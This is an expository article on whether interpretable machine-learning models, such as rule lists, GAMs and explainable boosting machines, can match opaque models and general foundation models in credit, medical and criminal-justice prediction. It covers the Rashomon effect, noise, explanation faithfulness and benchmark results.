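# General, interpretable-by-design AI versus task-specific opaque models in high-stakes decisions

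## What is being compared, and what would "no loss of performance" mean?

Banks, hospitals and courts use machine-learning models to estimate the risk that a borrower will default, a patient has a tumour or a defendant will offend again. Such a model is a formula that a computer fits to past cases. Many of these models handle only one task and are too complicated for anyone to follow. Researchers in interpretable machine learning build models whose reasoning a person can read, and some of them hold that this sacrifices little or no accuracy. Other researchers build large general models that handle many tasks after one round of training. Whether one system can be both readable and general, and still perform as well as the specialised models it would replace, depends heavily on what is being compared.

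### One loan application, two models

In 2018 the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), whose credit score dominates US consumer lending, ran a public competition using about 10,000 applications for home equity lines of credit, which are loans secured on the borrower's house. Each record has 23 columns of credit history, and the task is to predict whether the borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years.

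*Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (Lawless, Dash and colleagues, 2021) prints a winning entry that consists of two rules. The first predicts good repayment if the applicant has at least 23 satisfactory accounts, a risk estimate of at least 70 (a summary score on which higher is safer) and revolving debt of at most 63% of the credit limit. The second predicts good repayment if the applicant has at most 22 satisfactory accounts, a risk estimate of at least 76 and revolving debt of at most 78% of the limit. Everyone else counts as a bad risk.

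Suppose an applicant has 15 satisfactory accounts, a risk estimate of 72 and debt at 40% of the limit. The rule for people with few accounts requires a risk estimate of at least 76, so the lender refuses. The applicant can see why and knows that four more points on the risk estimate, or eight more satisfactory accounts, would have reversed the decision.

A random forest given the same application averages the answers of many decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions. Lawless and colleagues used 100 trees. A person with full access to the forest could trace the application through every tree and still not know why the average came out as it did. On applicants held back from training, the forest was right 73.1% of the time and the rule-learning method 71.7%. IBM's *AI Explainability 360* (2021) reports 72% accuracy for the two-rule model, against about 74% for the best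 model of any kind. With the rules, the lender gets one or two fewer correct answers in a hundred but can state a reason for its decision, as the law requires in many places.

### How many tasks, and can anyone read it?

Arguments about models like these often merge the question of how many tasks a model serves with the question of whether a person can follow its computation. The answers are independent, and real systems include all four combinations of general or task-specific and interpretable or opaque.

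| | A person can read the computation | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **One task** | The two-rule loan model | The random forest fitted to the same loan data |
| **Many tasks** | Steerling-8B, a language model | TabPFN-3.5, a model for tabular data |

TabPFN-3.5, built by the company Prior Labs, makes predictions for almost any table of records, such as hospital charts or loan books. It has 220 million numerical weights, which nobody can read one by one. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that this family of models ranks first on all seven benchmarks in its main comparison. The company Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, which writes text, so that named concepts feed directly into the choice of each word. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available interpretable-by-design language model.

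The strongest general systems of 2026 are opaque. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) opens by observing that the most capable AI systems are also the least understood. The paper's own model, Steerling-8B, comes within roughly 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That is a respectable result, but the comparison is with small open models, not the leading ones.

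Opacity also differs from secrecy. If a confidential credit-scoring formula is simple, publishing it would make it readable, but a large neural network stays opaque after publication.

### Explanations after the fact and explanations built in

The usual remedy for an opaque model is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, give an example from consumer credit scores. A consumer might be praised for using less than 30% of the available credit and also warned that having fewer than five accounts looks risky. Chen and colleagues find the two notices contradictory, though both could be true of one formula. The consumer doesn't have the formula, which would show how much each factor matters and whether opening an account would help more than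 it hurts.

A post-hoc explanation may not match the model's computation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants readable models for high-stakes decisions. She argues in Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI’s Black Boxes* that a post-hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong, because one that was always right could replace the model.

An explanation that does match is faithful, and Madsen and colleagues turn this into a test with two conditions. They call one agreement. Use the explanation to predict how the output will move if some input or internal part changes, then make the change and look. The explanation passes if

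|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ,

where ξ is a tolerance fixed in advance. If the stated reason for a refusal is that high debt added 20 points of risk, then removing the debt should remove about 20 points. The other condition, validity, concerns the change itself: it must be of a kind the model met in training. Blank out the income field in a model that has never seen a blank one, and the output reflects guesswork about a strange input, whatever the role of income may be.

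Interpretability by design further requires that the parts a person reads are the same parts that compute the output. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) offers a practical check, which is that the readable parts must be on the path of the computation, so that editing them directly changes the result. The two-rule model passes, because if 76 were changed to 70 in the rule for people with few accounts, the applicant described above would get the loan. A post-hoc report on the random forest fails, because deleting it leaves the forest's output unchanged.

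The check is less strict than it sounds, because Gao and colleagues also allow hybrid designs in which some information bypasses the readable parts to preserve performance. Madsen and colleagues ask developers of such systems to report how much of each output the readable parts account for, and to make sure the human label on each part describes what it encodes.

### Three senses of "interpretable"

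*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three things people mean when they call a model interpretable by design.

A model is simulatable if a person can work through every step from the inputs to the output in a reasonable time. The two loan rules and a short decision tree all qualify.

A model is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has a plain meaning, even when there are too many to hold in mind together. Chen and colleagues built a loan model of this kind for the FICO data. It sorts the 23 columns into ten themes, such as delinquency and length of credit history, computes a risk for each theme, and combines the ten. Within a theme, it adds points. For example, a borrower with a risk estimate of 33 gets 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 1.799 points towards default. Few people would run the whole model by hand, but anyone can check which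 threshold contributed which number.

Algorithmic transparency, Lipton's remaining sense, concerns the learning procedure. One can prove that fitting a linear regression converges to a single solution, but modern neural networks have no such guarantee. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) classifies k-nearest neighbours as algorithmically transparent. The method predicts the outcome of a new case from the outcomes of the most similar past cases, so the procedure is obvious even though there is no compact formula to inspect.

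Lipton was sceptical that any family of models is inherently readable. A linear model with thousands of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Individual weights can also mislead. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also record old age or a weak immune system.

The two systems in the readable column of the table above are not equally readable. Nobody can simulate Steerling-8B. A reader can break the score of each candidate word into contributions from named concepts plus a remainder. But the module that makes this possible holds only about 4% of the weights, and Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the rest is understandable to humans. So far, general systems have become readable only in this partial, decomposable sense.

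### A general method is not a general model

"General" is also ambiguous, because it can describe a method or a fitted model. Billa and colleagues tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets, which took more than 700,000 training runs. The methods are general in that the same software can fit a decision tree to medical or financial records. But each dataset needed its own fitted model, because a tree fitted to loans is useless for pneumonia.

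A general model is trained once and then used for many tasks. Researchers call it a foundation model when it is large and trained on broad data. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes how the kind made for tables works. Developers train the model on a vast number of tables, many of them synthetic, so that it learns patterns that recur across prediction problems. A bank then gives the model a single input containing past loans with known outcomes and the new applications. The model returns a default probability for each application without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning, where the model uses examples in its input instead of being fitted to them.

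This convenience makes predictions harder to explain, because each one now depends on both the bank's records and what the model learned in pretraining. Baesens and colleagues want validators to ask whether a stated reason comes from the records or from pretraining.

So even strong evidence that readable methods work across many fields shows only that analysts can build a new readable model for each field, not that a readable general model exists.

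### Ranking, catching and being right about the risk

Performance has to be quantified, and the common metrics measure different things. Suppose a model assigns default risks to five borrowers, and two of them later default.

| Borrower | Outcome | Predicted risk | The same risk, halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Defaulted | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| B | Defaulted | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| C | Repaid | 0.60 | 0.30 |
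| D | Repaid | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| E | Repaid | 0.10 | 0.05 |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the share of pairs of one defaulter and one borrower who repaid in which the defaulter has the higher predicted risk. There are six such pairs here, and only B and C are ranked wrongly, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

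Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model catches at a chosen cut-off. If the lender refuses everyone at 0.5 or above, it catches A and misses B, so sensitivity is 50%. If it lowers the cut-off to 0.35, it catches both but still refuses C, who would have repaid.

Calibration asks whether the probabilities themselves are right. The predicted risks average 0.40 and two borrowers in five defaulted, so on average they are.

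Halving every risk, as in the last column, leaves the order of the borrowers and the AUC of 0.83 unchanged. But the average prediction drops to 0.20, half the true rate, so a lender who sets money aside on that basis will run short. At the 0.5 cut-off, the model now catches no defaulters. Plain accuracy reflects none of this, since three answers in five are correct before and after. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* makes a similar point about screening for rare diseases, where a model that labels every patient healthy achieves high accuracy but has no clinical value. *Beyond AUC*, an oncology guide, advises against clinical use of a model with a high AUC but poor calibration and no net benefit to patients.

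### The rival, the test data and the measure

Whether an interpretable model loses any performance depends on the model it is compared with, the test cases and the performance measure. Changing any one of these can easily reverse the conclusion, as the loan data show.

Lawless and colleagues found their rules 1.4 percentage points less accurate than a random forest. Chen and colleagues ran an earlier version of the same rule method on the same FICO data and got 71.1% accuracy, but their random forest reached only 67.9% on the original columns. The readable model loses in the first paper and wins by more than three points in the second, mainly because the second paper's forest is weaker. Input preparation explains part of such differences. Chen and colleagues' own additive model, which cuts each column at well-chosen thresholds, reached an AUC of 0.806. XGBoost, a popular opaque method that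 combines many small trees, scored 0.782 on the original columns and 0.800 with the same thresholds. Most of the additive model's apparent lead therefore came from the preparation, and the remaining difference is small enough to call a tie. A tie with the best opaque model of 2021 is also weak evidence of a tie with the best one of 2026. In Baesens and colleagues' comparison of 33 methods, the four with the highest AUC for predicting default were all tabular foundation models, none of which Chen and colleagues tested.

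The choice of test data matters most when conditions change after training. Researchers usually hold back a random part of one dataset, which guarantees that the test cases resemble the training cases. In real use, the cases may come from a new hospital, a new country or a later year, a change known as distribution shift. In Prior Labs' tests, TabPFN-3.5 led the benchmark overall, but carefully tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks did best on new groups and later periods. On smaller tables, of up to 100,000 rows, the two were level. The mix of cases can matter as much as their origin. Baesens and colleagues removed defaulters step by step from six large loan portfolios. When defaulters made up 15% of cases, the opaque method CatBoost beat logistic regression, a readable model with one weight per input, by 0.770 to 0.716 in AUC. At 0.25%, logistic regression was slightly ahead, by 0.689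 to 0.683. Because the removal was artificial, portfolios with naturally few defaults may behave differently.

Which model performs better can depend on the measure. In Chen and colleagues' table, the rule method is more accurate than the random forest but has a much lower AUC, 0.621 against 0.744, partly because rules that answer only "good" or "bad" cannot rank people who get the same answer. That ranking matters to a lender who sets interest rates by risk, but may not matter to one who only approves or refuses. Calibration can favour the readable model. Across the 14 default datasets of Baesens and colleagues, the foundation model TabPFN-3 had the best average AUC, 0.764, compared with 0.715 for logistic regression. Yet TabPFN-3 underestimated the average default rate in all 14, by 1.42 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was off by 0.08. This is a weaker point for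 the readable model than it first appears, because a separate recalibration step can often correct such a bias, and TabPFN-3 still led on scores that compare each predicted probability with its outcome.

A measure also needs a margin, since "no loss" cannot mean exactly equal scores. Baesens and colleagues treat a difference of up to 0.01 in AUC as negligible. They estimate a 0.43 probability that TabPFN-3 and CatBoost are equivalent by that standard, and a 0.87 probability that TabPFN-3 outperforms logistic regression, the standard interpretable model in lending, by more than the margin.

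## Why might a readable model be as accurate as an opaque one?

Several models can have nearly the lowest error, and on many tabular datasets a very large number do. The main theoretical argument for readable models is that, among so many, some may be simple enough to read.

### Breiman's many models

Very different models can predict about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses tell very different stories about one crime. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) gives the example of finding the best linear formula that uses only five of 30 input columns. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting formulas usually have an error within 1% of the lowest. He prints three such formulas as an illustration. No column appears in all three, and only one appears in two. In his experiments,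 removing 2–3% of the training cases could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained one small neural network 100 times and reached 32 distinct solutions that predicted about equally well.

Breiman thought readable models were less accurate despite the effect. He compared single decision trees with random forests on ten datasets, and the forest made fewer errors on every one. The tree was wrong 12.4% of the time when recognising letters of the alphabet, and the forest 3.4%. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He advised analysts to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand the model.

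### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against building an opaque model and explaining it afterwards when the stakes are high, partly because readable models are often just as accurate. When the input variables are meaningful and well prepared, simple methods such as logistic regression often predict about as well as random forests or neural networks. In her example, a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. By reading the models, the project team found errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

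Rudin's other premises are that post-hoc explanations of opaque models can be wrong about what a prediction was based on, or too incomplete to use. For example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, and concluded that the scores depend on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, only inputs such as age and criminal history that correlate with it. Her example of an incomplete explanation is a heat map, which shows which part of a photograph influenced a neural network but not how. The maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are nearly the same.

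Opaque scores are also hard to combine with facts outside the database. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who wants to consider it cannot tell how far to adjust the score. Finally, complicated models are prone to clerical mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person, so if clerks mistype 1% of entries, 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%, of forms will contain at least one mistake.

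Rudin concludes that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable one exists. As a weaker alternative, she proposes that anyone introducing an opaque model be required to report how well readable methods do on the same task.

Some of Rudin's examples show the harm of secrecy or of too many inputs rather than of opacity. She notes that COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner published it. The larger weakness is that her conclusion depends on the claim that a readable model can be as accurate as an opaque one. If it is, there is no reason to accept the drawbacks of an opaque model, but if it predicts worse, someone has to weigh those drawbacks against missed tumours or bad loans. In 2018 Rudin supported the claim mostly with experience, saying that she had never met a high-stakes application that needed a fully opaque model.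 The theoretical support came from work on Breiman's effect.

### The set of good models

Let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. Write L̂(f) for the share of training cases that model f gets wrong, and f̂ for the model in F that gets the fewest wrong. The Rashomon set for a tolerance θ is

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }.

If the best model is wrong on 27% of cases and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model that is wrong on at most 28%. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives one to three percentage points of accuracy as a typical tolerance. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of F, or the fraction of models in the class that are good.

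With these terms, *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) can state the disputed trade-off exactly: it arises when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one.

Requiring a model to be readable can even improve its accuracy. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat this requirement as a restriction to a subset of the models and split a trained model's error into two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the class, and estimation error is the extra error from having picked a model on limited data. A restriction can never lower approximation error, but it can lower estimation error. For example, if the best model in a large class is wrong 18% of the time and overfitting adds 4 percentage points, the trained model is wrong 22% of the time. If the best readable model is wrong 19% of the time and overfitting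 adds only 1 point, the trained readable model is wrong 20% of the time. With far more data, overfitting would add almost nothing to either error rate, and the model from the large class would be more accurate.

The Rashomon effect also weakens post-hoc explanation. Madsen and colleagues point out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one arbitrary model from a set of similarly accurate ones. They cite work in which models with nearly identical accuracy disagreed on whether the same input raised or lowered the prediction. Readable models have the same limitation, since a lender using two equally accurate rule lists may refuse different borrowers for different reasons, even though each list faithfully shows the reasons for its own results.

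### When does a simple class contain a good model?

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, take a complex class F₂ and a simpler class F₁ inside it. Their basic theorem assumes that some model in F₁ has a true error, meaning its error on the whole population, within γ of the best in F₂. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε, the lowest training error in F₁ satisfies

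L̂(f̂₁) ≤ L(f₂*) + γ + b√(ln(1/ε) / 2n),

where L(f₂*) is the lowest true error in F₂, n is the number of training cases and b is the largest possible loss on one case. With 10,000 cases, b = 1 and ε = 0.01, the last term is about 1.5 percentage points. A matching lower bound limits how far this training error can flatter the simple model, and it is tighter when F₁ is small.

The theorem assumes that the good simple model exists. Nobody can check this assumption directly because it concerns the whole population, but the paper gives two ways to make it plausible.

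One way to estimate whether a simple class of models contains a good one is to treat it as a random sample of the complex class. If a share r of all models is good and the simple class holds m models, it misses every good one with probability (1 − r)ᵐ. For m = 5,000, that probability is about 0.7% when r = 0.001 and about 99.5% when r = 0.000001. Under this assumption, a simple class is nearly certain to contain a good model only if good models are common enough.

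Real ratios are far too small for this to work. Semenova and her co-authors estimated them for decision trees of depth seven on 38 public datasets, with a tolerance of five percentage points. Even the ratios they call large were around 10⁻³⁷ percent, so a random sample would need more than 10³⁹ models to have a good chance of including one within that tolerance. They also say that the random draw is artificial.

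The more realistic argument assumes that every good complex model has a simple model within some distance δ. It also assumes that the loss is smooth, so that moving a distance δ changes it by at most Kδ for some constant K. The nearby simple model's loss is then at most Kδ higher than the complex model's. If the Rashomon set is large enough to hold many separate balls of models, it contains at least one simple model for each ball.

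Whether a simple model can come that close to a complex one depends heavily on the number of inputs. Ten flat steps can follow a steadily rising risk curve from 0 to 1 to within 0.05, which is why a short points table can replace a smooth curve. But for step functions on a fixed grid over d inputs, the error bound that Semenova and colleagues cite shrinks only as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of pieces. Halving the bound takes 2ᵈ times as many pieces, or about a million times as many with 20 inputs. A small readable model can therefore match a complex one only if few inputs matter or if they combine in a simple way, such as by adding up. Tabular data often meet that condition, but the theorem does not prove this.

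In the experiments, the team ran logistic regression, single trees, forests, boosted trees and support vector machines on the same 38 datasets. Wherever the ratio was large, the five methods came within about five points of each other. So an analyst who finds that very different methods perform about equally well has some reason to look for a readable model that does too. This evidence is loose, though, because five points is a wide margin. In the FICO comparison by Lawless and colleagues, the gap between the random forest and the method that learned the two loan rules was less than a third of that. The five methods also sometimes performed about equally well when the measured ratio was small.

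### Why noise helps

Good models seem to be common where outcomes are partly random. Whether someone is arrested within two years depends on events that no record contains, such as finding a job. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) call this label noise in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* and trace its effects in four steps.

Suppose a model is wrong on a share e of cases, and chance then flips each outcome with probability ρ. Its error rate becomes e + ρ(1 − 2e). With e = 0.10 and ρ = 0.20, the error rate rises to 0.26. The variance of the model's loss, which was e(1 − e) before the flips, rises from 0.09 to 0.19, and the paper proves that such noise always increases this variance. Higher variance makes training error a poorer guide to error on new cases. An analyst who checks models on held-back data notices the problem and switches to a simpler class of models. When the researchers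 added noise to four real datasets, the best tree depth fell. A simpler class also contains a larger fraction of good models. The paper proves this for decision trees under assumptions that include some columns being useless by themselves, and finds the same pattern across 19 datasets.

In that last step, "good" means close to the best model in the simple class, which could still be worse than the best complex model. The analyst's check on held-back data provides the comparison with complex models. The paper also acknowledges that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental.

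The flipping formula gives a more direct reason for noise to favour simple models. A competing model that was wrong on 15% of the original cases is now wrong on 29%, so its five-point disadvantage shrinks to three. In general, random flips multiply every gap in error by 1 − 2ρ, so more models fall within any fixed tolerance of the best one.

Breiman's table partly fits this account. On the diabetes data, the forest was wrong on 24.2% of cases, and the single tree was only 1.1 points worse. On the letters data, where the right answer is almost always clear from the input, the tree was 9 points worse. The glass data don't fit, because the forest's error was nearly as high as on diabetes, at 22.0%, but the tree's was 30.4%. A high error rate can also come from having few cases, and the glass dataset has only 214.

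Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the advantage of neural networks depends on whether a problem is noisy. She accepts that they dominate vision and language, which she regards as noiseless because a picture of a chair always shows a chair. On many noisy problems, she says, they have made no progress "because they can't". *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) likewise contrasts noisy problems with those where a complicated function determines the labels without noise.

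Rudin also thinks Breiman defined "simple" too narrowly, as linear formulas and trees grown by a 1984 method that never searched for the best tree. Bruce Hoadley of Fair Isaac made the same objection to Breiman in 2001. Hoadley's readable credit scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data, and every version with 27 to 36 inputs did equally well. Breiman called this result an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm.

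Results from 2026 suggest that "can't" is too strong. Loan default is a noisy outcome, yet the opaque TabPFN-3 clearly outperformed logistic regression in the comparison by Baesens and colleagues. Rudin could fairly answer that logistic regression is one of the linear models she considers too simple, and that a better test would compare TabPFN-3 with additive curves and optimised trees. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) reports a smaller disadvantage for readable rules in allocating kidneys from deceased donors. The rules settled 93.5% of cases, and the average decision cost was 9.1% higher than with the opaque method XGBoost. Most of the increase came from the less certain cases.

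Language is harder to explain with the noise account. Rudin calls a problem noisy if the same input can have different outcomes. Next-word prediction fits that definition because many words can follow the same text, yet large neural networks dominate it. Noise allows many models to be about equally accurate, but they include a simple one only if simple models can come close to the accuracy of complex ones.

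### One model for several tasks

The argument so far concerns a single task, but a general model must be good at several. Suppose that 0.1% of models are good at predicting loan defaults, and 0.1% are good at predicting deaths from pneumonia. If the two are independent, so that being good at one doesn't change a model's chance of being good at the other, the share good at both is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. More generally, if a share r of models is good at each of k independent tasks, the share good at all of them is rᵏ.

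| Tasks | Share of models good at all of them | Chance that 5,000 random models include none | Random models needed for a 99% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 4,600 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 99.5% | 4.6 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9995% | 4.6 billion |

These numbers are illustrative, and they depend heavily on the assumption that being good at one task is independent of being good at the other. If a tenth of the models that are good at loans were also good at pneumonia, the share would be 1 in 10,000 and the chance of missing them all 61%. If the tasks conflicted, there might be no model good at both. Each added task leaves fewer models to choose from, unless the same models are good at all the tasks.

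Opaque general models face the same shrinkage, but their developers can add weights until some setting of those weights handles every task. Developers of a readable model can also add parts, but each addition gives people more to read. Using a separate short rule list for each task would keep every list readable, but the result would be a collection of task-specific models rather than one general model.

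Other requirements also narrow the choice of model. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* finds that it is difficult for a single near-optimal model to meet two criteria of trustworthiness at once, even within classes of readable models.

### Finding the model

Knowing that a good readable model exists does not produce it. Rudin describes the search as minimising

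(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model),

where size might be the number of rules in a list or leaves on a tree. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth having only if it removes at least one percentage point of error.

Versions of this problem are NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance quickly. *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) proves that learning a decision tree stays NP-hard even if the answer may be any fixed number of times larger than the smallest tree. Requiring a short model can itself cause the difficulty, as in a case given by Dziugaite and colleagues where learning a short logical formula is intractable but learning a longer one is not.

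Rudin answers that these are worst cases and that real datasets are often manageable. CORELS, an algorithm for finding rule lists, uses theorems to eliminate most candidates without examining them. On arrest records from Broward County, Florida, it found the optimal list in under a minute. The list has three rules, based on age, sex and prior offences, and Rudin reports that it predicts about as well as COMPAS. Billa and colleagues found that an optimal sparse-tree method took up to about 100 times as much computing time as ordinary trees, which a court or hospital could usually manage. The commercial obstacle may be greater, because a company that charges for each prediction has little reason to look for three rules that anyone could use for free.

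### When the inputs mean nothing

Rudin limits her claim about accuracy to structured data with meaningful columns, and theory shows why a readable model's accuracy depends on the features it is built from. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) studies how well a decision tree built from a fixed set of simple yes-or-no questions can imitate a more complicated classifier. Suppose the classifier separates points inside a circle from points outside it. If the questions are only about a point's height, no tree can imitate the classifier well, because points at the same height may lie inside or outside the circle. If the questions can be about which side of any straight line a point falls on, trees can come as close as desired, but they need more and more lines as the data crowd around the circle's edge. If there is an empty gap around the circle,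 a polygon drawn in the gap separates the two groups, so a tree of fixed depth is enough for any data that leave this gap.

The paper proves that every combination of classifier and questions behaves in one of these three ways, provided the questions are simple in a technical sense. If any limit on the tree's depth holds for all data, then a constant limit also holds. A tree of that depth may still be too large for anyone to read, and the theorem does not address how to find the tree.

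Readable models are harder to build for raw images or text, because the individual inputs mean little to a person. Anyone can apply the rule "predict cancer if pixel 40,112 is brighter than 0.6", but a doctor would learn nothing from it. The pixels must first be turned into features that have names, and in practice a neural network usually does this. Rudin proposes building readable structure into the network itself. For example, the network can classify an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images.

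Madsen and colleagues extend the Rashomon argument to language models. A large network can usually reach the same performance with many different internal mechanisms, so they constrain training to favour mechanisms that people can read. Their model, Steerling-8B, performs worse than open models of similar size that used more training computation. The gap could come from the constraint, the smaller amount of computation, or both.

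## How well do readable models do on medical, credit and court records?

Hospital charts, loan files and arrest records mostly consist of columns that people can understand, such as age, income or the number of earlier arrests. If the argument from many good models is right, readable models should do well on them. Researchers have compared methods on large collections of such tables, and the most accurate readable model is usually a sum of curves.

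### A risk score as a sum of curves

A generalised additive model (GAM) gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, it has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d).

The left side is the log-odds of the outcome, which is 0 when p is 50% and negative when p is lower. The constant β₀ sets the starting level, and each f turns one input into an amount to add or subtract. In logistic regression every f is a straight line, so ten more years of age always add the same amount. In a GAM, the age curve can stay flat until 65 and then rise. A plot of that curve shows the full effect of age on the log-odds, because age appears nowhere else in the model.

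The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that builds its curves from many small decision trees. To predict deaths from pneumonia, the software starts by giving every patient the average risk, say 11%. It then fits a tiny tree that can split only on age to the residuals, meaning each patient's outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival) minus the predicted probability. If 20% of patients over 75 died, their average residual is 0.20 − 0.11 = 0.09, so the tree raises their score. The software adds only a small fraction of the tree, perhaps a hundredth, to the age curve. It recomputes the residuals, does the same for blood pressure and every other column, and then returns to age. After thousands of such rounds, it adds up all the age trees to get a single step-shaped curve, which replaces the separate trees.

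This procedure is a form of boosting. Opaque methods such as XGBoost and LightGBM also boost small trees, but one of their trees may split on age, then blood pressure, then age again, so a plot of a single input can't show what that input does.

The small steps also affect what the curves mean. If two columns carry similar information, such as earlier arrests and earlier convictions, fitting one column completely before starting the next would give nearly all the credit to the first. The method instead alternates between columns, which divides the credit between them. A fairly flat curve for arrests may therefore mean only that the convictions curve already covers most of the same information.

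A pure sum misses combinations, such as a drug that is dangerous only for people with weak kidneys. An EBM therefore adds some two-input terms, written f_jk(x_j, x_k). After fitting the single curves, the software holds them fixed and checks how much of the remaining error each pair of columns could remove. It then keeps and fits the best few pairs. A person can read each pair as a coloured grid, with one input along each side. With 46 inputs there are 1,035 possible pairs, so limiting their number keeps the model readable. The model can't capture effects that depend on three inputs at once unless curves and pairs can approximate them.

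Here is one patient's score, with made-up numbers.

| Term | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Constant | −2.1 |
| Age 78 | +0.6 |
| High blood urea | +0.5 |
| No cancer | −0.1 |
| Asthma | −0.3 |
| Pair: age 78 with high blood urea | +0.1 |
| Total | −1.3 |

The total converts to a probability of p = 1 / (1 + e^1.3) = 1 / (1 + 3.67) = 0.21, so the patient has a 21% risk of dying. Without the asthma term, the total would be −1.0 and the risk 27%, so asthma lowers the risk by six percentage points. The same −0.3 would lower the risk of a patient who started at 5% by only about one point, because equal steps in log-odds change a probability less when it is near zero.

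### Points and trees

A points-based score is a cruder sum that a nurse or a court clerk can do without a computer. Dividing the contributions above by 0.3 and rounding gives the patient 2 points for age, 2 for urea, −1 for asthma and 0 for everything else. The total of 3 points corresponds to a log-odds of −2.1 + 3 × 0.3 = −1.2, or a risk of 23%, compared with 21% before rounding. Rounding after fitting can cause larger errors when there are many small contributions, so newer methods choose the whole numbers during fitting.

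The usual algorithm for growing a decision tree is greedy. It picks the question that most improves the tree at that step, repeats this within each branch, and never revisits an earlier choice. Sparse-tree methods such as GOSDT (generalised optimal sparse decision trees) instead search over whole trees for the best balance of error and size. Billa and colleagues found that GOSDT's trees had far fewer nodes than ordinary ones but predicted slightly less well. GOSDT's trees are "optimal" for the training data and the chosen penalty on size, so they may not have the lowest error on new cases.

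### Do GAMs match the standard opaque methods?

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 public tables. They tuned every model extensively and cross-validated it, repeatedly training on part of a table and testing on the rest, for a total of 68,500 runs, or about 245 for each model on each table. They conclude that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on tabular data.

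The study gives good reason to reject a strict trade-off, in which giving up readability always improves accuracy. Opaque models could still be more accurate on some tables, or slightly more accurate on most. Mathias Kraus, who co-wrote the study, also led the work on IGANN, one of the strongest GAMs, which fits its curves with neural networks. That is no reason to dismiss the result, but it makes independent comparisons more valuable.

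Billa and colleagues compared readable methods on 216 tables, 137 with a numerical outcome, such as a price, and 79 with a yes-or-no outcome. They count sixteen methods, but four appear in both groups, so only twelve are distinct. On numerical outcomes, the EBM ranked first by a clear margin, followed by IGANN, polynomial regression and symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula that fits the data. However, direct comparisons of the scores showed no statistically significant difference between symbolic regression and the EBM. Plain linear models did worst. On yes-or-no outcomes, the kind that matters most for diagnosis, lending and bail, the EBM had only a slight lead and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart.

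IGANN's developers had earlier found that it could outperform the EBM. Billa and colleagues attribute the different result to the earlier study's settings, which allowed the EBM no pair terms.

The researchers also tested the models on cases that differed from the training data. For numerical outcomes, they held out one quarter of the outcome range at a time, so a model might be trained on cheap and mid-priced houses and tested only on expensive ones. For yes-or-no outcomes, they changed the share of positive cases by up to a factor of two. The EBM, IGANN and symbolic regression still performed best for numerical outcomes, while decision trees and polynomial regression did relatively worse than before. These shifts are artificial and concern only the outcome, whereas a new hospital may also measure blood pressure differently or admit sicker patients.

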